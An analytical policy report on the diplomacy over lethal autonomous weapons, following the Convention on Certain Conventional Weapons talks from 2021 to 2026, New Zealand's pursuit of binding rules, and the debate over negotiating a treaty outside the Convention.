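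Austria warned on 16 December that such a broad mandate carried a severe danger of protracted discussion, and doubted that something was better than nothing on such an urgent issue. The United States answered that disappointment was not failure, and that multilateralism meant continuing to work until states could agree. That argument is reasonable when the participants are moving closer together, but less persuasive when some of them are content with no agreement, because they lose little from delay.

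The conference adopted the mandate on 17 December. It gave the group 10 days of meetings in 2022, half its previous number, although most delegations had wanted 15 or 20.

### Who blocked the mandate

Accounts differ on which states were to blame for the failure. Acheson focused on Russia's conduct on the final day, when its objections also removed a reference to the harm caused by cluster munitions and a plan for three days of talks on mines. Bruun reported that many delegations saw Russia as a significant obstacle in the expert group. But SIPRI, the Stockholm institute that published Bruun's account, later wrote in its yearbook that India and Cuba in particular had objected to most of the draft report. Stop Killer Robots held the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Russia responsible for the deletions of 8 December. Human Rights Watch blamed Russia, the United States, India and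 Israel for the outcome of the conference.

News reports also differed in the states they named. *UN talks on killer robots delayed without deal* (2021), a Reuters article in Daily Sabah, cited unnamed sources who listed Russia, India and the United States among the doubters. The Japan Times listed Japan first, ahead of the United States. Japan did resist binding rules, but the newspaper may have listed it first because of its readership.

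The speaker lists in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* fit the accounts that give Russia the largest role. On 8 December, including the discussion of the procedural report, Russia took the floor 15 times, the United Kingdom 10, India eight, and the United States and Cuba seven each. Japan spoke three times and China not at all. These counts do not show what anyone said, and Panama, which wanted stronger action, spoke six times. Cuba also supported a treaty, so its reasons for objecting to the draft may have been different from India's.

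Russia probably did the most to limit what the final texts contained, because it opposed even voluntary new rules and kept objecting to the end. Even without Russia's opposition, the conference might not have opened treaty negotiations, since India also wanted to renew the old mandate and the United States had rejected a binding instrument. If Russia alone had given way, the most likely gain would have been a fuller political declaration or work on a voluntary code, and even the declaration would have needed changes to satisfy India, Turkey and the United States.

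## Responses to the failure and the choice of forum

The American representative called the result of the Sixth Review Conference "a dream mandate" for all countries because it ruled out no particular outcome, as Kahn reported in the Fortune article *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots* (2021). Noel Sharkey, a retired robotics professor who speaks for the Stop Killer Robots campaign, called the result "a complete failure". Treaty supporters now had to decide whether to keep working through the Convention or to negotiate elsewhere, where no single state could stop them.

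### What Twyford said after the conference

Twyford does not appear to have commented publicly on the result in the days after the conference. On the day the conference ended, The New York Times published his warning about autonomous weapons lowering the threshold for war, but he was not commenting on the outcome.

Stop Killer Robots' reaction, *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails*, cited Twyford and the Austrian foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, as ministers who had called for new international law. Amnesty International UK made the same point. Both groups thought treaty supporters might now need a process outside the Convention, but this was the campaigners' own conclusion.

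Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) provides better evidence of what Twyford wanted. It reports that New Zealand's disarmament minister appealed at the conference for negotiations on legally binding prohibitions and controls. The report does not name the minister, but Twyford held the post. New Zealand's video statement of 13 December was therefore probably his, and it seems to have included the explicit request for negotiations missing from Acheson's summary.

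Twyford was blunter in August 2022, when Russia blocked the final text of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference. He called this "an act of diplomatic sabotage" and said that Russia had behaved similarly in many other international forums, according to RNZ's *Government accuses Russia of 'diplomatic sabotage' over nuclear weapons stance* (2022). He may have had the CCW in mind, though the report does not mention it. Russia was not the only state that had resisted a treaty at the CCW talks in Geneva.

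In January 2023, a month before he left the post, Twyford published *Advocating for peace* (Twyford, 2023), an article based on a speech at a military base. He argued that disarmament diplomacy had to rest on a realistic understanding of modern warfare, and wrote that New Zealand looked to multilateral institutions for solutions, often together with countries that shared its values. Either side of the argument about which forum to use could have accepted both points.

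### The call for restraint by 16 states

New Zealand's clearest official response to the outcome was a joint statement that Switzerland delivered at the conference. The other signatories were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Chile, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, Mexico, the Netherlands, Norway, South Africa and Sweden. The signatories said that repeating earlier discussions did not do justice to the work already done. In their view, a state should use the consensus rule to defend its own position only "responsibly and seldom", after trying every other option.

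Bruun dates the statement to 8 December, the last day of the expert group's session. But her footnote links to a Review Conference document dated 17 December, the conference's final day, and Human Rights Watch also places the statement on that day. The later date is almost certainly correct, so the 16 states were responding to the conference's outcome and not just to the expert group's thin report.

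The signatories asked states with a veto to use it less, but had no means of making them do so. They did not propose changing the consensus rule or leaving the Convention. Their frustration extended beyond committed treaty supporters, since Bruun describes Switzerland as not supporting a binding instrument at the time. It also extended beyond autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch reported that Russia and Cuba blocked an Irish proposal at the same conference for informal consultations on incendiary weapons, although 20 countries had asked for dedicated discussions of the existing protocol.

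### The case for negotiating elsewhere

Supporters of a separate process looked to the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. Canada hosted the negotiations that led to the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, and Norway did the same for the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. In both cases, governments frustrated with a consensus forum went outside the United Nations, although UN agencies supported them. The UN General Assembly offered another route, which states had used for the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons.

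In these negotiations, governments that wanted a treaty did not need the consent of those that opposed it. Human Rights Watch attributes the negotiations' success to a shared purpose, decisions by vote, clear deadlines and wide participation, including by survivors and campaign groups. The shared purpose may have mattered most, because a government that opposed the treaty could stay away but could not make the others weaken the text to win its support.

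A separate treaty can also influence countries that refuse to join. The United States has joined neither the landmine treaty nor the one on cluster munitions, but in 2014 it promised not to use landmines outside the Korean Peninsula. Many manufacturers also stopped making them, according to Kahn. Such a treaty could also cover police use of autonomous weapons, which Verity Coyle of Amnesty International said was outside the Convention's scope.

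Events in 2022 strengthened the argument. In March, Russia refused to adopt the expert group's agenda, ostensibly because sanctions over its invasion of Ukraine prevented its representatives from travelling to Geneva. Delegations spent two of their five days on procedure and the other three in closed informal sessions. In July, Russia and India tried to stop a campaign group from commenting on the draft report. Many states, including New Zealand, defended the group, and the chair let it continue. As SIPRI recorded, many diplomats were already disillusioned by the Review Conference, and the question of whether the Convention was the right forum came up again that year.

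Some campaigners thought New Zealand might host separate negotiations, because its government had promised to play "a leadership role". Sharkey told Kahn that hosting could cost millions of dollars. In their 2021 policy, ministers had left open the option of using other forums, but New Zealand has not taken on the role of host.

### The case for keeping the military powers in the room

Robert Trager, a professor of international relations who attended the 2021 conference for the Centre for the Governance of AI, doubted that the landmine model would work. He told Kahn that countries were unlikely to give up autonomous weapons if they feared that an adversary would acquire them. He also said that governments had understood the uses and limits of landmines and cluster munitions when they negotiated treaties on them, but did not yet know what they would be giving up with autonomous weapons.

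Pakistan was a leading supporter of a binding instrument, but maintained that it needed autonomous weapons to counter India's unless a ban covered every country. A treaty without India might therefore lose Pakistan as well. It would mostly restrain countries that had no plans to build the weapons, while the states building them carried on. Recent experience with landmines gives this argument some support. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty.

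Trager's point about uncertainty is less convincing, because it may be easier to give up a weapon before armed forces depend on it, as with blinding lasers. By November 2026, activists were saying that drones able to strike targets independently had appeared in some conflict zones, though not widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. Governments now know more about what they would give up under a treaty, which may make the leading military powers less willing to accept one.

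A protocol negotiated within the Convention might not bind Russia or the United States either, because states accept each protocol separately. These states would be more likely to join it, though, because they would have helped write the text and chosen not to block it. This advantage matters little if they will not agree to any binding text.

The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Stuart Russell proposed a narrower treaty that the major powers might accept. It would ban autonomous weapons below a certain size that mainly target people, such as small drones that attack in swarms. Tegmark argued that the United States and Russia had their own reasons to keep such weapons away from terrorists and criminals, but would be more reluctant to give up systems that attack tanks or ships. Sharkey called this a fringe view and said that campaigners were just as concerned about large autonomous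 aircraft. The narrower ban would still have covered many of the weapons that target people, which New Zealand's domestic campaigners most wanted to prohibit.

### New Zealand at the General Assembly

New Zealand looked for support in the General Assembly without giving up on the Convention. On 21 October 2022 it joined 69 other states in the *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which Austria delivered in the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Australia also signed.

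The 70 states recognised the importance of "internationally agreed rules and limits" and described growing agreement on the two-tier approach. To get this range of signatures, they had to keep the text general. They did not call for a treaty, and the measures they proposed included principles and good practices as well as limits. Even so, Russia, China, India and Israel did not sign. The statement suggests that Washington would support fairly general language about rules, but it is not evidence that the United States had moved towards binding ones.

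In 2023 New Zealand co-sponsored the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, which requested a report from the Secretary-General. The Assembly adopted it by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and adopted a second resolution in 2024 by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. Russia voted against both. New Zealand called itself a "main sponsor" of the 2025 resolution in its *2025 UNGA First Committee Cluster statement* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, 2025). On 29 October 2026, 163 states supported a fourth resolution in the First Committee, according to Stop Killer Robots.

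These are large majorities, but Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states. New Zealand also said that the 2025 text supported the work of the Convention's expert group, so a vote for it was not a vote to move negotiations to New York.

In 2024, after a change of government, Cabinet reaffirmed the policy that Twyford had announced, although the new government had appointed no disarmament minister. MFAT states that New Zealand continues to seek binding prohibitions and regulation. Early in 2024, the country also endorsed an American-led political declaration on military AI as an interim step. The ministry had set up a working group of officials and outside experts on autonomous weapons in 2022, but its meetings are now on hold.

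New Zealand was still defending the Convention in November 2024, when its ambassador in Geneva, Lucy Duncan, told the other parties that the treaty had "continued value in setting international rules on specific weapons", according to MFAT's *Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2024).

### Progress on a draft text

Some developments suggested that the expert group might still succeed. In 2023 the parties told it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", although the United States had worried in 2021 that the word "instrument" favoured a treaty. Australia had warned in 2021 against regulating too early, but in the First Committee's 2023 debate it wanted the group to "elaborate prohibitions and regulations", according to a United Nations record.

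From 2024 the group's Dutch chair developed a "rolling text", a draft he revised after delegations discussed it. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations and that they were ready to begin them within the Convention. A year later more than 70 states supported this position, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, a monitoring project linked to Stop Killer Robots.

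However, the consensus rule had not changed. Reaching Critical Will reported that the parties' annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes and had no general debate. According to Magnus Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), the expert group adopted a report in September 2026 that the United States and Russia had helped weaken. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.

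### The Seventh Review Conference

The next Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to reach a binding agreement by the end of that year. Before the meeting, New Zealand joined Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and Panama in proposing negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Five of the seven countries, including New Zealand, had also written the 2021 joint paper. The proposal is a clearer commitment than the "forward-leaning mandate" that ministers had asked for in 2021. News reports on the conference's outcome do not quote a New Zealand delegate.

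The Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states in favour of a treaty halfway through the week (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune.

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and delegations later moved the bargaining over the mandate behind closed doors. Løvold gives the most detailed account of how the wording changed:

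| Stage | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts that states would presume to be a protocol, then the same instrument without that presumption |
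| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

By two in the morning, treaty supporters had given up any commitment to a binding result. Russia still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed. According to what delegates said in the corridors, the head of the Russian delegation had told others that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

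The conference president, Julien Thöni, said states had agreed to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years (*UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'*, The Brussels Times, 2026). If so, the practical difference between "elaborate" and "negotiate" may be small. The instrument's legal status matters more. Either a voluntary code or a protocol would satisfy the mandate, and any party can block a decision to make the text binding.

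Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement", but accepted that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. The expert group can now work on an instrument with a target date of 2028, whereas in 2021 it could only elaborate "possible measures". But after five more years of talks, the parties had agreed to no more than the group's chair proposed in late 2021, which Bruun reported was to work towards an "instrument on the regulation of weapons systems".

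### The choice after 2026

The Seventh Review Conference weakened the argument that patience would eventually persuade the military powers. Supporters made repeated concessions overnight, but Russia still would not accept the word "negotiate". Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people from these weapons would have to seek rules outside the Convention. Stop Killer Robots had already said in 2021 that an outside process was the only apparent way forward, but most treaty supporters, including New Zealand, spent the following years trying to start negotiations inside the Convention.

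Ninety-eight states are more than enough to begin a separate negotiation, and they would not need Russia's permission. Canada and Norway did not have to wait for every military power when they began theirs. But a government that supports a treaty in Geneva, where it knows Russia will probably block one, may not be ready to join a treaty that its rivals or allies reject. New Zealand would face that choice too, because its policy is to seek binding rules while keeping its forces able to work with those of the United States.
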